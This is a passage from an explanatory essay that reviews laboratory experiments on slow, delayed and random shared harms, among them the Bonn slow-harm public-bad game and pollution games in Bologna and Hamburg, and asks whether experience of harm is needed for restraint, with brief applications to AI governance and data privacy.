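# Do people and AI developers hold back from shared harm only after they have felt it?

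## What the question asks and what evidence could answer it

Some actions, such as burning coal or driving into a crowded city, benefit the person who takes them but do a little harm to everyone, including that person. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied when people hold back from such actions, including whether they do so because they foresee the harm or only after they have felt it. The same question applies to the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the lawmakers who regulate them, since a chatbot can earn money at once while its harms to users build up over months or years.

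Suppose four farms draw on one well. An extra hour of pumping earns a farm €8 in crops, but it also lowers the water level, so all four farms must each pay €3 more to pump the water they need. If one farm pumps the extra hour, it gains €5 after its own added pumping cost, and its three neighbours lose €9 in total. If all four do, each earns €8 more from crops but pays €12 more for pumping.

Economists call this a social dilemma because each farm does better by pumping, whatever the others do, but all four do worse if they all pump than if none does. If *b* is the private gain, *h* the harm to each member and *N* the size of the group, the dilemma exists whenever *h* < *b* < *Nh*, which for the farms is 3 < 8 < 12. The falling water is a public bad, a harm that everyone in a group suffers, whoever caused it. A farm shows restraint when it leaves its pump off, because it gives up a private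 gain, or accepts a loss, to reduce a harm that falls on the whole group.

Farms that care only about their own income will pump water. Repeating the game for a known number of seasons does not help, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last season, and so nobody has a reason in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024) go through this reasoning in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, a laboratory experiment in Bonn with a slowly building harm, and point out that real groups do better than it predicts. One reason is that many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as enough others do. Their restraint depends on what they believe about their neighbours, so it can collapse even when the water has not changed.

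### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that people hold back once they have felt a harm can mean at least three things. "Experience helps" means that suffering a harm increases restraint afterwards. "Experience is needed" makes the stronger claim that people show little or no restraint until they have suffered the harm. "Experience outweighs warning" means that suffering a harm changes behaviour more than a warning with the same information does.

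| Claim | What would count against it | What looks like support but falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Experience helps | Groups that suffered the harm show no more restraint afterwards than similar groups that did not | One group that held back after a loss, with no group to compare it with |
| Experience is needed | Clear restraint among people whom the harm has not yet reached | Restraint that rose after a loss but was already substantial before it |
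| Experience outweighs warning | A warning with the same content changes behaviour as much or more | A loss that changed behaviour where vaguer warnings had failed |

The middle row follows an old rule, which Levy explains in *Case Studies* (2008). A claim that some condition is necessary can be refuted only by a case where the outcome occurs without the condition. Four farms that agree on a pumping limit while the well is still full would therefore refute the claim that people hold back only after they have felt the harm. Four farms that run the well dry and carry on pumping would not refute that claim, but they would refute the claim that experience is *enough*. If many groups behave like them, they also weaken the claim that experience helps.

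*Cooperative protection against stochastic losses* (Köke, Lange and Nicklisch, 2026) reports a laboratory game played by 280 Hamburg students in groups of four. In each period, a player could spend 5 of 25 tokens to reduce either the size or the probability of damage to the whole group. In the first period, before any damage, between 53% and 68% of players spent the tokens, depending on the version of the game. This is evidence against the claim that experience is needed, at least for people who have just read the rules. Where damage struck by chance, players who had not contributed tended to start after a hit, while those who had been contributing became more likely to stop. An average over the group could hide these opposite responses to experience.

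### How a harm arrives, and why its timing should not matter

Farmers can know about harm before they suffer it. Harm is anticipated when they have been told of it or can work it out, for example from a hydrologist's forecast. It is measured when a gauge shows the water level dropping while every pump still runs. It is experienced when a pump runs dry.

The harm can come in different ways. Gradual harm builds up in small steps, such as the water sinking by a centimetre a week. With delayed harm, the effects of this summer's pumping appear only after two years. When harm is random, heavy pumping only raises the odds that the well fails in a dry summer, so a lucky group may go a decade without a failure. A threatened harm, such as the collapse of the well if total pumping passes some limit, may never happen. These differences determine what experience a group can learn from. A group facing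 gradual harm experiences it from the first week but may not notice, while a group facing a single final collapse has no chance to do better after feeling the harm.

Suppose the total cost is fixed. An hour's pumping costs each farm €3, either at once or as 30 cents in each of the next ten seasons. A farmer who foresees these costs and values a euro in ten years as much as a euro today faces the same total either way. If she is selfish, she compares her €8 gain with her own €3 cost and pumps. If she cares about the group, she compares the €8 with the group's €12 cost and holds back. The payment schedule doesn't affect either decision, so if farmers pump more when the cost comes slowly, something other than the total must be influencing them.

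The argument holds only if the farmer still owns the farm when the last 30 cents fall due and can find out what her neighbours pump without relying on the water level. An experimenter can meet both conditions by charging players for all outstanding harm when the game ends and reporting the group's choices after each round. Outside the laboratory these conditions often fail, and then the timing of harm can matter even to someone who forecasts it perfectly.

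### What else could explain the same behaviour

Suppose the farms do pump more when the water falls slowly, and cut back after their first loss-making season. Several explanations would fit this pattern equally well, including that the farms had to feel the harm before they would cut back.

One is impatience. Impatient people give a loss next year less weight than the same loss today, and many give extra weight to whatever is immediate. An impatient farmer foresees that the water will fall and pumps anyway. Egberts and colleagues ruled this out by paying everyone at the end of the session, so that losses from early and late rounds affected players' pay at the same time.

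People may also hold back only after a loss because they didn't understand the game beforehand. Adding up many small future losses is hard, and a farmer who cuts back after a bad season may only then have worked out the rules. Test questions before the game help detect poor understanding. Researchers can also have a person play with programs that copy her own last move. She then has no one to exploit or care about, so mistakes in adding up the losses can be seen separately from those motives.

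Harm can also give people new information. A dry pump may convince farmers that the hydrologist was right, or show them how shallow the well is. If they then cut back, that is ordinary learning, and a better report might have had the same effect without the loss. To separate the effect of feeling a harm from the effect of learning from it, researchers need a harm that gives no new information. The Hamburg game is useful because it meets this condition. Its players knew the odds, and damage in one period did not change the odds in the next, yet players changed their behaviour after damage occurred. Köke and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with players judging a strategy by how well it would have done last time. A test of whether experience outweighs warning also needs a loss that reveals no more than the warning did, because extra information could explain the loss's greater effect.

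A falling water level also suggests that neighbours have been pumping hard, and a conditional cooperator who notices this may start doing the same. The harm then reduces restraint because of what it reveals about other people, which can mask any restraining effect of the loss itself. In the Hamburg game, players learned after every period how many of the group had paid, and a player was more likely to pay next time when more of the others had paid.

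The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is that people hold a self-serving belief that they are doing no real harm. Egberts and colleagues describe a person who wants both to earn money and to think well of herself, and who does both by deciding that her pumping hardly matters. This is easy to believe when the harm is slow, but not once the loss is visible. This explanation overlaps with the claim that experience helps, but it also predicts that delay should worsen the behavior of considerate people most, because selfish people don't need an excuse.

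### Choices from experience and choices from description

Psychologists have separately studied whether experience or information influences people more, and their evidence does not always favour experience. In the standard reference, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see what it produced, and then chose one for a single draw with real money.

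One of the six problems resembles a rare disaster. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across the problems, people acted as if they gave rare events too much weight when they chose from description and too little when they chose from experience.

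Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times each, and seven draws miss a one-in-ten event nearly half the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true rate went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its true rate. Seeing the loss therefore made people more careful, which is consistent with "experience helps", but the readers were on average more careful than the samplers, which counts against "experience outweighs warning". Recent draws also had more influence. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half, so even a disaster that someone has seen loses influence as quiet periods follow it.

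Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, review the dispute over whether anything beyond unlucky sampling causes people to underweight rare events. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description persists even when the frequencies people saw match the described ones. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports weaker underweighting when the rare outcome is also extreme.

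These are private gambles, and the button-pressers watched losses they did not bear, so the results carry over to shared harm only with caution. One point does carry over, which is that experience includes the times when nothing went wrong. If the well fails one summer in ten, about 59% of farmers who have pumped for five summers have never seen it fail. Their experience is that pumping is safe, and it may outweigh a warning that reaches them now. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) studies this situation, in which people hear of a danger only after they have taken the risk without harm. Harvey, of University College London, reports that warnings added to a series of risky choices could even increase risk taking, and that the amount of earlier experience made no difference. To compare experience with warnings fairly, researchers therefore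 have to state what people had experienced before they were warned.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Restraint on new technologies also comes late for a reason that has little to do with feeling. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). He argued that early on, when society could still control a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so, and by the time the harm is plain, control is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and private while its harms tend to be delayed and collective, as with the four farms.

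*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed their systems widely. In Collingridge's account, lawmakers wait because they lack knowledge, and reliable early measurements would inform them as well as seeing victims would. If he is right, the late discovery of AI risks doesn't prove that lawmakers must see victims before they act. His account also explains why harm may not lead to restraint, since an industry that has grown up around a technology will resist change however clear the damage is.

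Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless either, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised, among other things, keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that society can later correct. The *UCLA Law Review* article finds that control has worked well in some fields, including new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, as when a disruptive invention emits known pollutants. It also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because engineers built layers of precaution into those systems against accidents that most operators would never see. The engineers also learned a good deal from minor failures, so their foresight rested partly on experience.

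### Cases that come to notice because of the harm

Most real examples of restraint reach the public as stories about damage. A product hurts people, a scandal follows, and the company changes the product. Even a long list of such stories cannot show that companies act only after harm, because the harm is what put each story on the list. The list leaves out a company that quietly dropped a dangerous feature before release, and four farms that never let their shared water level fall.

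Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), shows how badly a choice of cases can mislead. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown fast and kept their trade unions weak, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes rated a much larger set of developing countries on growth and labour repression, and the relationship disappeared because governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often.

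Which cases to study depends on the claim. To test whether experiencing harm is necessary for restraint, a researcher following Levy's rule would collect instances of restraint and check whether harm came before each. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues for sampling all relevant cases, including those without restraint, because each adds some information. A test of whether experiencing harm makes restraint more likely must include harms that were not followed by restraint.

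Even a complete list of surviving cases can mislead if others have disappeared. Geddes gives the example of states that failed to adopt a military innovation in the sixteenth century and lost their independence. Someone surveying states in the eighteenth century would find that all of them had adopted it. A survey of today's AI companies could mislead in a similar way if firms that held back early lost their customers to firms that did not.

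## A laboratory harm that builds up slowly: the Bonn experiment

In the summer of 2024, 252 people came to a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn to play a game much like the one the four farms face. Egberts and colleagues wanted to know whether groups find a harm harder to control when it builds up slowly than when it arrives at once. In the laboratory, they could set the speed of the harm and assign people to each speed at random. Outside it, they would have needed two public bads that differed only in speed, and something close to a lottery to decide who faced which.

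They concluded that slow harm makes people less cooperative over time because people have not yet experienced the damage. Their data moderately support the claim that slow harm has this effect, but their evidence for the cause comes from a weaker test.

### How the game worked

Most of the participants (192) played in fixed groups of four. Each started with €28 and knew that the game would last 20 rounds. In every round, each player chose how many points, from 0 to 15, to contribute to a project that paid her but harmed the group. Each point cost her 1 cent and returned 10, a gain of 9 cents, but in the long run it also took 3 cents from every member of the group, including her.

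So a player who contributes a point gains a net 6 cents, while the other three lose 9 cents between them. This is the farms' dilemma with slightly different numbers, 3 < 9 < 12 instead of 3 < 8 < 12. A selfish player contributes all 15 points in every round. If all four do this, each finishes with €19 instead of the €28 each would have kept if nobody had contributed. The temptation is large because a player who contributed everything while the other three contributed nothing would finish with €46.

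The experimenters calculated a player's payoff in cents for round *t* as

payoff = 9*c* − *μ*(*C*ₜ + *δC*ₜ₋₁ + *δ*²*C*ₜ₋₂ + …)

*c* is the number of points she contributes in that round and *C*ₜ is the total from all four players. The carry-over factor *δ* is the share of past harmful contributions that still counts in the next round. (Egberts and colleagues call it the "decay factor", though a higher value means the harm fades more slowly.) The sum in brackets is the stock of harmful contributions, which grows when players add to it and shrinks when they stop. The multiplier *μ* is the number of cents each player loses per round for every point in the stock.

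Half the groups played with a carry-over factor (*δ*) of 0.1 and the other half with 0.9. On its own, the higher factor would have made each point far more damaging, because its harm would have lasted longer. To cancel this out, the experimenters set the multiplier (*μ*) at 2.7 for the first set of groups and 0.3 for the second. A single point does harm of *μ* in its first round, *μδ* in the next, then *μδ*², and so on, which adds up to *μ*/(1 − *δ*). The total is 2.7/0.9 = 3 cents for the first set and 0.3/0.1 = 3 cents for the second.

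Under the slow schedule, a point contributed in round 20 would take only 0.3 cents from each player before the game ended, so late contributions would have been nearly harmless. The experimenters therefore made a final deduction after the last round, equal to all the harm the remaining stock would have done if the game had continued forever. With that deduction, a point costs every player 3 cents, regardless of the round or schedule.

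### The same harm on two schedules

With a carry-over factor of 0.1, a point does 90% of its harm in the round in which the player contributes it, and almost all the rest in the next. With a factor of 0.9, it does only 10% of its harm in the first round and takes seven rounds to do half. About an eighth of the harm from a point contributed in round 1 is still to come at the end of round 20.

The difference is clearest in a group where all four players contribute 15 points every round. The table gives each player's payoff in cents.

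| Round | Fast harm (*δ* = 0.1) | Slow harm (*δ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27 | +117 |
| 2 | −43 | +101 |
| 7 | −45 | +41 |
| 13 | −45 | +1 |
| 14 | −45 | −4 |
| 20 | −45 | −23 |
| Final deduction | −20 | −1,423 |
| Whole game | −900 | −900 |

These players lose money from the start under fast harm, but under slow harm their accounts grow in each of the first 13 rounds. Each of those rounds will eventually leave every player 45 cents poorer, because a private gain of 135 cents comes with 180 cents of harm. At the end of round 13, a player's account is €6.23 above where it began. If the whole group stopped contributing then, the deductions still due from those 13 rounds would bring the account to €5.85 below its starting level.

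Even if all four players contributed only 5 points in every round, or only 1, their payoffs would stay positive through round 13 and turn negative in round 14, because gains and losses would shrink in the same proportion.

Participants were told all of this before they played. Their written instructions called the situation a social dilemma, stated that each point would cost every member 3 cents in the long run, and included a worked diagram of how the harm carries over. Participants then answered control questions, including what a player would lose in all if the others contributed 12 points in round 1, and what the loss would be if they did so in round 17. The answer to both is 36 cents. A wrong answer brought up a hint, and nobody could start playing until everyone in the room had answered every question correctly. On average, participants took about 15 minutes and gave nine or ten wrong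 answers. The harm was therefore anticipated harm for everyone, and the two sets of groups differed only in how soon it became experienced harm.

### Playing against copies of oneself

The other 60 participants each played with three computer players instead of other people. The computer players chose at random in the first round, then in each later round copied the participant's choice from the round before. Half of these participants faced fast harm and half faced slow harm.

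The computer players remove the dilemma by copying the participant. If she contributes a point, she gains 9 cents and loses 3 from the harm it causes. The three computer players then contribute a point each, which costs her another 9 cents, so she loses 3 cents overall. She earns the most by contributing nothing for 19 rounds and then 15 points in round 20, when they can no longer copy her, which earns her an extra 90 cents.

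Only 10 of the 30 people facing fast harm and 5 of the 30 facing slow harm followed the best plan exactly. Many others switched back and forth between high and low contributions. Across all rounds, about 51% of choices under fast harm and 36% under slow harm matched the plan, a difference that could be due to chance. The trends over time differed more clearly. Average contributions stayed level at a little under 4 points under fast harm, but rose under slow harm from about 3.4 points in the first round to 5.8 in the nineteenth. So slow harm led people to make mistakes even when they alone suffered from it.

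### What the groups did

People in groups contributed much more than people playing with copies, as the experimenters had predicted. Their contributions over the whole game averaged 8.5 points per player per round under fast harm and 9.7 under slow harm. These contributions cost the average player between €5 and €6 compared with a group that never contributed.

Egberts and colleagues had also predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that slow harm would raise the level of contributions. The average contribution was 1.22 points higher under slow harm, and it was higher in 19 of the 20 rounds. But the standard error was 0.92, so the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a difference of 3 points, a fifth of the maximum. There were only 24 groups on each schedule, and groups varied widely, so the experiment could have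 missed a moderate effect.

A further prediction, that groups under slow harm would do worse as time went on, had more support. Contributions rose by 0.244 points per round under fast harm and by 0.303 under slow harm. The gap of 0.059 per round is statistically significant, and on the fitted lines it widens the difference between the two schedules from 0.7 points in the first round to 1.8 in the last. The result is somewhat fragile, because when the experimenters allowed the trends to curve, by adding the square of the round number, neither term measuring a difference in trend was still significant. Those two terms are highly correlated and split the effect, so this doesn't show that the difference is absent, but its size and shape are uncertain.

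The rise under fast harm matters as much as the gap, because feeling the harm did not stop cooperation from declining. In those groups, nearly all the damage arrived in the round that caused it. Players felt it from the beginning, yet on the fitted line they still went from about 6 points in the first round to nearly 11 in the last. Cooperation also declined in a climate game with lasting pollution. In *Carbon is forever* (Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, 2018), it began at a high level and then deteriorated as the stock of pollution grew.

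After the game, participants took a standard test of how much weight they give to other people's earnings. It classed 133 of the 192 group members as prosocial and 59 as individualistic. The individualists had contributed about 2.4 points more per round, which suggests that the choices reflected people's values rather than just guesses. But slow harm raised contributions by almost exactly the same amount in both types.

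If slow harm gives considerate people an excuse, the effect should have been larger among the prosocial players. There was no sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of up to 1.7 points in either direction. People also took the test after 20 rounds with their group, which may have influenced their answers. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea, though it could still be true.

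Egberts and colleagues also checked whether misunderstanding explained the differences in cooperation. They measured comprehension by how long each person took to answer the control questions. This measure worked well among people who played with copies, where each extra minute was associated with 3.4 percentage points fewer choices that matched the best plan. In the groups, it did not predict contributions, and the experimenters concluded that poor understanding could not account for the differences.

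This conclusion is too strong. A person playing with copies of themselves should contribute zero for 19 rounds, so every mistake in those rounds raises contributions. In a group, a selfish player should contribute 15 points and a player who cares equally about everyone should contribute none. Confusion could therefore raise some players' contributions and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. Since slow harm misled people who were playing only with copies of themselves, it would be surprising if it did not also mislead people playing with three strangers.

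### Whether missing experience explains the difference

To test their explanation, Egberts and colleagues identified the first round in which each player's payoff was negative. They then estimated how much players contributed in each of the next ten rounds, compared with the rest of the game. Contributions were 2.2 points lower in the round right after a first loss, and 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9 points lower in the three rounds after that. In later rounds, the difference was mostly indistinguishable from statistical noise. A plot of average contributions also shows an immediate drop after the first loss under both schedules, followed by a slow return to the earlier level.

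With these variables in the statistical model, the effect of slow harm was not significant. The experimenters inferred that slowness matters only because it shields players from bad experiences for a long time, and that players try to control the problem only after they have had one.

The inference fails because the model tests the wrong effect. It estimates the difference in the *level* of contributions between slow and fast harm, which was not significant even without the experience variables. If missing experience explained that difference, adding those variables should have moved the estimate towards zero, but it fell by less than 5%, from 1.22 points to 1.17. The significant result was the steeper *rise* in contributions under slow harm, which this model leaves out. A proper test would add the first losses to the model that contains the rise and check whether the 0.059 estimate for it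 gets smaller. The 2024 discussion paper reports no such test.

The size of the drop is also doubtful, because the model has no term for the round number. Under fast harm, a player gains 9 cents for each point she contributes and loses 2.7 cents for each point her group contributes, so she loses money in the first round if she contributes less than 30% of the group's total. Four players cannot all contribute 30% or more, so every group that contributed anything had at least one member whose first loss came in round 1. If all four contributed equally, all of them had their first loss in that round.

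For these players, the four rounds after the first loss are rounds 2 to 5 of the game, when contributions were low anyway. On the fitted line for fast harm, those rounds are 2.1, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3 points below the average for the whole game. These gaps are close to the reported drops of 2.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9 points, so much of the apparent effect of a loss may be due to many losses coming early.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Under slow harm, players who contributed about as much as their neighbours had their first loss much later, when average contributions had already risen. Their contributions still fell by an estimated 1.7 points or so in the following round. A general upward trend also cannot easily explain the immediate cut shown in the plot, since it would raise contributions from one round to the next.

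But the experiment did not randomly assign who lost money or when. Whatever a player contributes, she is more likely to lose money the more the other three contribute. She therefore tends to have her first loss just as she learns that the others are contributing heavily, and she may be responding to that rather than to the loss. Unusually high group totals also tend to be followed by lower ones, regardless of what players feel. The Hamburg game from the previous section gives better evidence on this point because a random draw decided whether damage struck.

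A first loss is also a crude measure of having felt harm, because very different losses enter the model in the same way. Someone who contributes nothing has no gain to offset the deduction, so if just one of her neighbours contributes a single point under slow harm, her payoff is −0.3 cents and she counts as having felt harm. Another player may profit for 13 rounds and then lose a few cents, with a debt of over €12 still to come.

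### What the computer players reveal

The participants who played with copies are the hardest test of the explanation. Slow harm made their contributions rise faster, by an extra 0.129 points per round. This was about twice the effect in groups, although the difference could be due to chance. But the pattern after a first loss was much weaker. Contributions were about 1 point lower in each of the next five rounds, and only two of the five estimates were statistically significant. With 60 people the estimates are rough, so they don't show that these players ignored losses altogether.

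Egberts and colleagues infer from the contrast that the response to a loss comes mostly from dealing with other people. If so, that response is unlikely to explain why slow harm was worse for people who played alone. The experimenters themselves call the larger effect among these players somewhat surprising and leave it to later research.

A simpler possibility is that players learned from their gains. When a player in a group adds a point, her payoff in that round rises by 8.7 cents under slow harm and 6.3 cents under fast harm. The long-run gain is 6 cents in both cases, so the slow schedule exaggerates the reward for contributing. People who tend to repeat whatever has just paid off would contribute more and more under both schedules, and faster under slow harm, which is what happened.

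The same explanation fits the people who played with copies. Under fast harm, an extra point earns them 6.3 cents but then costs them 8.4 cents in the next round, when the three copies do the same. That loss is hard to miss, and contributions stayed level. Under slow harm, an extra point earns them 8.7 cents and costs only 1.2 cents in the next round. The remaining losses are spread thinly over all later rounds, and contributions rose.

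The experiment did not test this account, and it could be wrong. It also describes an effect of experience, but a different one from the discussion paper's. The problem would be less that players had not yet felt a harm than that they had repeatedly felt a profit. Hertwig and colleagues' button-pressers similarly learned from a run of draws in which the rare loss never came up. The two accounts also differ on how well a single early loss would work as a remedy. It should help for some time if players need to feel a loss, but if they are learning from profits, its effect should wear off as soon as the profits return. In Bonn, most of the drop was gone within about five rounds.

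### How the three claims fare

The experiment modestly supports the claim that experiencing harm helps people hold back. Groups that experienced the harm early increased their contributions somewhat more slowly than groups that experienced it late. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because the experimenters assigned the schedules at random. Players also cut back after a first loss, though the size of that response is uncertain and it did not last. However, the fast-harm groups suffered losses almost from the first round and still ended up contributing more than two thirds of what they could.

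Players did not need to experience the harm before they held back, although the discussion paper comes close to saying they did. On the fitted lines, they contributed between 6 and 7 of their 15 points in the first round, when no harm had yet reached anyone and a selfish player would have contributed all 15. Some of this restraint could be confusion, since people who picked numbers at random would average 7.5. But similar fitted lines for fast harm start at about 5.4 points for prosocial players and about 8.2 for individualists, a gap that random picking would not produce. Many people therefore held back because they foresaw what their contributions would do to others.

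The experiment does not show whether experience outweighs warning, because everyone read the same instructions and passed the same questions, so no group had a weaker or stronger warning to compare. It does show that behaviour could still get much worse after people had worked through a full and accurate description. A test of the claim would have to vary the description as well as the harm, for instance by showing some groups a running total of the deductions still to come. This would let players see the size of the coming harm without making them lose money any sooner. The screen in Bonn showed players what they and the others had contributed and what they had earned that round, but the paper's list of feedback includes no figure for future deductions.

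### Making harm felt sooner, or charging for it

Egberts and colleagues suggest making social harm more immediate, either by giving people timely feedback about the damage or by making them bear the expected harm in advance.

The Bonn data suggest that prompt feedback would achieve little by itself. In the fast-harm condition, nine tenths of the damage already showed up at once on the screen of everyone who suffered it. Contributions there were 1.2 points lower than under slow harm, though the difference may not be real, and they kept rising. With prompt feedback, a player can see what the group has done to her, but she still gains 6 cents on every point she adds.

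A charge works differently because it changes what a player gains by contributing. Suppose a player had to pay 9 cents for each point when she contributed it, equal to the harm that point would do to the other three players. She would gain 9 cents, pay 9, and lose another 3 from her own share of the harm, so even a selfish player would stop. Any charge above 6 cents would have the same effect on a player who calculated correctly. The charge would work before anyone had suffered, but somebody has to know the size of the future harm to set it. The experimenters knew it exactly, whereas Collingridge thought society would lack that knowledge about a new technology.

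Delay probably damages cooperation more in ordinary life than it did in Bonn, where the timing of payment ruled out impatience. Kölle and Lauer (2020), in *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, found that people cooperate substantially less when the benefits of cooperation are delayed, and more when the costs are. Holding back from a slow harm requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later, which makes cooperation less likely. Egberts and colleagues expect this to add to the effect they found.

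### Personal data as a public bad

One slow harm the experimenters had in mind comes from sharing personal data. A person who gives an app her location or shopping history gets something useful at once. Her data also help companies train algorithms to predict what people will do and want, and the predictions improve even for people who haven't shared their own data. Companies can use these predictions to set a different price for each customer or to steer people's choices online. Egberts and colleagues add that generative AI, which draws on vast datasets, increases the risk. Old data gradually lose their predictive value unless people keep supplying new data, so the example has its own version of the carry-over factor.

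Two of the three experimenters had developed the idea a decade earlier in *Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015). The paper argues that people who are careless with their own data also expose others who never agreed to it, contrary to the usual view that each person's data are theirs alone to protect. If everyone considers only their own benefit and expects others to do the same, a society will end up with too little privacy, even if all its members value it equally. Sharing data is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't care about privacy, just as a farmer who pumps water from a well may still want it to last.

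Fairfield and Engel were still hopeful, because people in public-goods experiments cooperate far more than this theory predicts. They noted that groups cooperate even more when members can talk to each other, when someone presents the problem in a helpful way, or when members can punish those who exploit the rest. With such help, they argued, communities could protect privacy without heavy-handed government intervention.

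All of this assumes a group whose members can recognise that they are one. In *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) asked for a clearer concept of the group, more analysis of the platforms on which groups meet, and an answer to what kind of government intervention privacy might need. The Bonn game shows why her questions matter. Its four players knew how many they were, saw after every round how much the group had contributed, and were told exactly what it had cost them. People who share data with an app have none of this information. Someone who pays a higher price because an algorithm has guessed what she can afford may never find out that she did, let alone whose data made the guess possible, so she may never have a first loss to learn from.

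## Laboratory damage that comes late, lasts or strikes at random

When players in Bonn cut back after a first loss, they may have been reacting to their neighbours' heavy contributions rather than to the loss. Two experiments in Bologna and one in Hamburg help separate these explanations, because in some versions luck decided when damage struck. In all three, many players held back before any damage had cost them money. Damage did not reliably make them hold back more, and often made them hold back less.

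### Pollution with late or accidental damage

Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017), in *Climate change*, describe a game in which groups of four chose how much to pollute. In every round, each player emitted between 1 and 18 units. Each extra unit earned her fewer tokens than the last and did about 8.3 tokens of damage to every member of the group, including her. The group did best if everyone emitted 3 units, but a selfish player in a single round did best with 12. Going from 3 units to 12 earned her 139 more tokens before damage, and the extra damage took 75 tokens from each of the four players.

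After each round there was a 92% chance of another, so nobody knew when the game would end. Even selfish players can hold back in such a game, because others can threaten to pollute more in later rounds if they cheat. In Bonn, everyone knew which round was the last, so that threat should not have deterred selfish players.

Each of the 180 participants played one of three versions:

- **Immediate damage** arrived in the round that caused it.
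- **Delayed damage** arrived two rounds later. It was 18% larger, to make up for the chance that the game would end first.
- **Random damage** took the form of accidents that cost a player 830 tokens, more than anyone could earn in a round. Each unit that anyone emitted raised every player's risk by about one percentage point, so the risk was 12% if all four emitted 3 units and 48% if they all emitted 12.

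The computer drew accidents separately for each player, so two people in the same group and round could fare differently by luck alone. After every round, players saw each other's emissions and damage.

Average emissions were 9.4 units with immediate damage, 7.9 with delayed damage and 8.5 with random damage, so groups did not cooperate less overall when damage was delayed or random. The evidence for lower emissions with delayed damage is fairly strong, but the difference for random damage was significant in only one of two kinds of test. The comparison is also weaker because the immediate-damage sessions took place in May 2015 and the others in 2016.

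Groups facing delayed damage began with emissions about 1.3 units lower, although no damage could reach them until the third round. Their emissions then rose by roughly 0.09 units per round, while the other versions showed no clear trend. In Bonn, slow-harm groups also got worse faster than fast-harm groups, so the two laboratories found similar changes in behaviour over time.

### Players who polluted more after an accident

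Players could already see their neighbours' emissions on the screen, so an accident gave them no useful new information about their neighbours. In the round after an accident, the player who had suffered it emitted about 1.3 units more, but the effect was gone by the following round. This estimate accounts for whether the others had been emitting heavily. Because luck largely determined who was hit, this increase is better evidence about the effect of a loss than the drop after first losses in Bonn.

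Ghidoni and colleagues interpret the increase as punishment. If players could not see one another's emissions, an accident would be a rough sign that someone had cheated, and raising emissions for a while would be a sensible response. Some players seem to have followed this rule even though they could see what others had emitted. Those who made more mistakes in a quiz on the instructions were more likely to do so, so the rule may have been a shortcut for people who found the full information hard to follow. Players may also have been trying to win their money back, but the experiment did not test this.

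In the immediate-damage version, retaliation can hide the restraint that follows a loss. Players emitted about 1.1 units more in the round after they lost money. But people lose money mainly when others pollute heavily, and they also retaliate against heavy polluters. When the researchers estimated the two reactions together, retaliation raised emissions by about 2.6 units, while a loss lowered them by about 1.4. With delayed damage, a loss lowered emissions in the next round by only about 0.2 units. These results give some support to the claim that experience helps, since a loss may make people more careful if they don't blame anyone for it. However, these losses did not strike at random, and emissions went up in the version where losses were nearly random.

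The researchers also sorted players by what came just before each one's largest jump in emissions. They could classify about half of the cases in the delayed and random versions. Of these, 42–45% had reacted only to other people's emissions, 19–30% only to damage, and the rest to both. These shares are rough because accidents hit each player in about a third of rounds, so many jumps would have followed one by coincidence. The method also covers only increases, so it cannot identify players who responded to an accident by polluting less.

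Groups with more players who reacted to damage tended to emit more. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that these players set off a cycle in which one of them has an accident and pollutes more, another player who watches emissions takes this for cheating and retaliates, and the extra pollution causes more accidents. When damage is delayed, the retaliation comes late and surprises the others, which might explain why emissions kept rising.

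As in Bonn, players may also have been learning from their gains, since extra pollution appears to cost nothing for two rounds. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Pollution that never goes away

The same three economists also varied how long pollution lasted in *Carbon is forever*. In one version, each unit did all its damage at once. In another, half of the accumulated pollution disappeared after every round. In the third, pollution stayed until the game ended, and each unit cost every player about 0.67 tokens in every remaining round. A game lasted 12.5 rounds on average, so the expected damage from a unit was again about 8.3 tokens per player in all versions. This study shares its immediate-damage groups with the one by Ghidoni and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

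Sixty people played each version, in up to four games with new partners each time. Over all rounds, emissions averaged 9.4 units with immediate damage, 8.8 with halving pollution and 8.5 with permanent pollution, differences small enough to be chance. The gap was wider in the first round of a game, when players emitted 8.3 units with immediate damage, 7.5 with halving pollution and 6.4 with permanent pollution. Emissions then rose by an estimated 0.67 units per round with permanent pollution, 0.25 with halving pollution and almost nothing with immediate damage.

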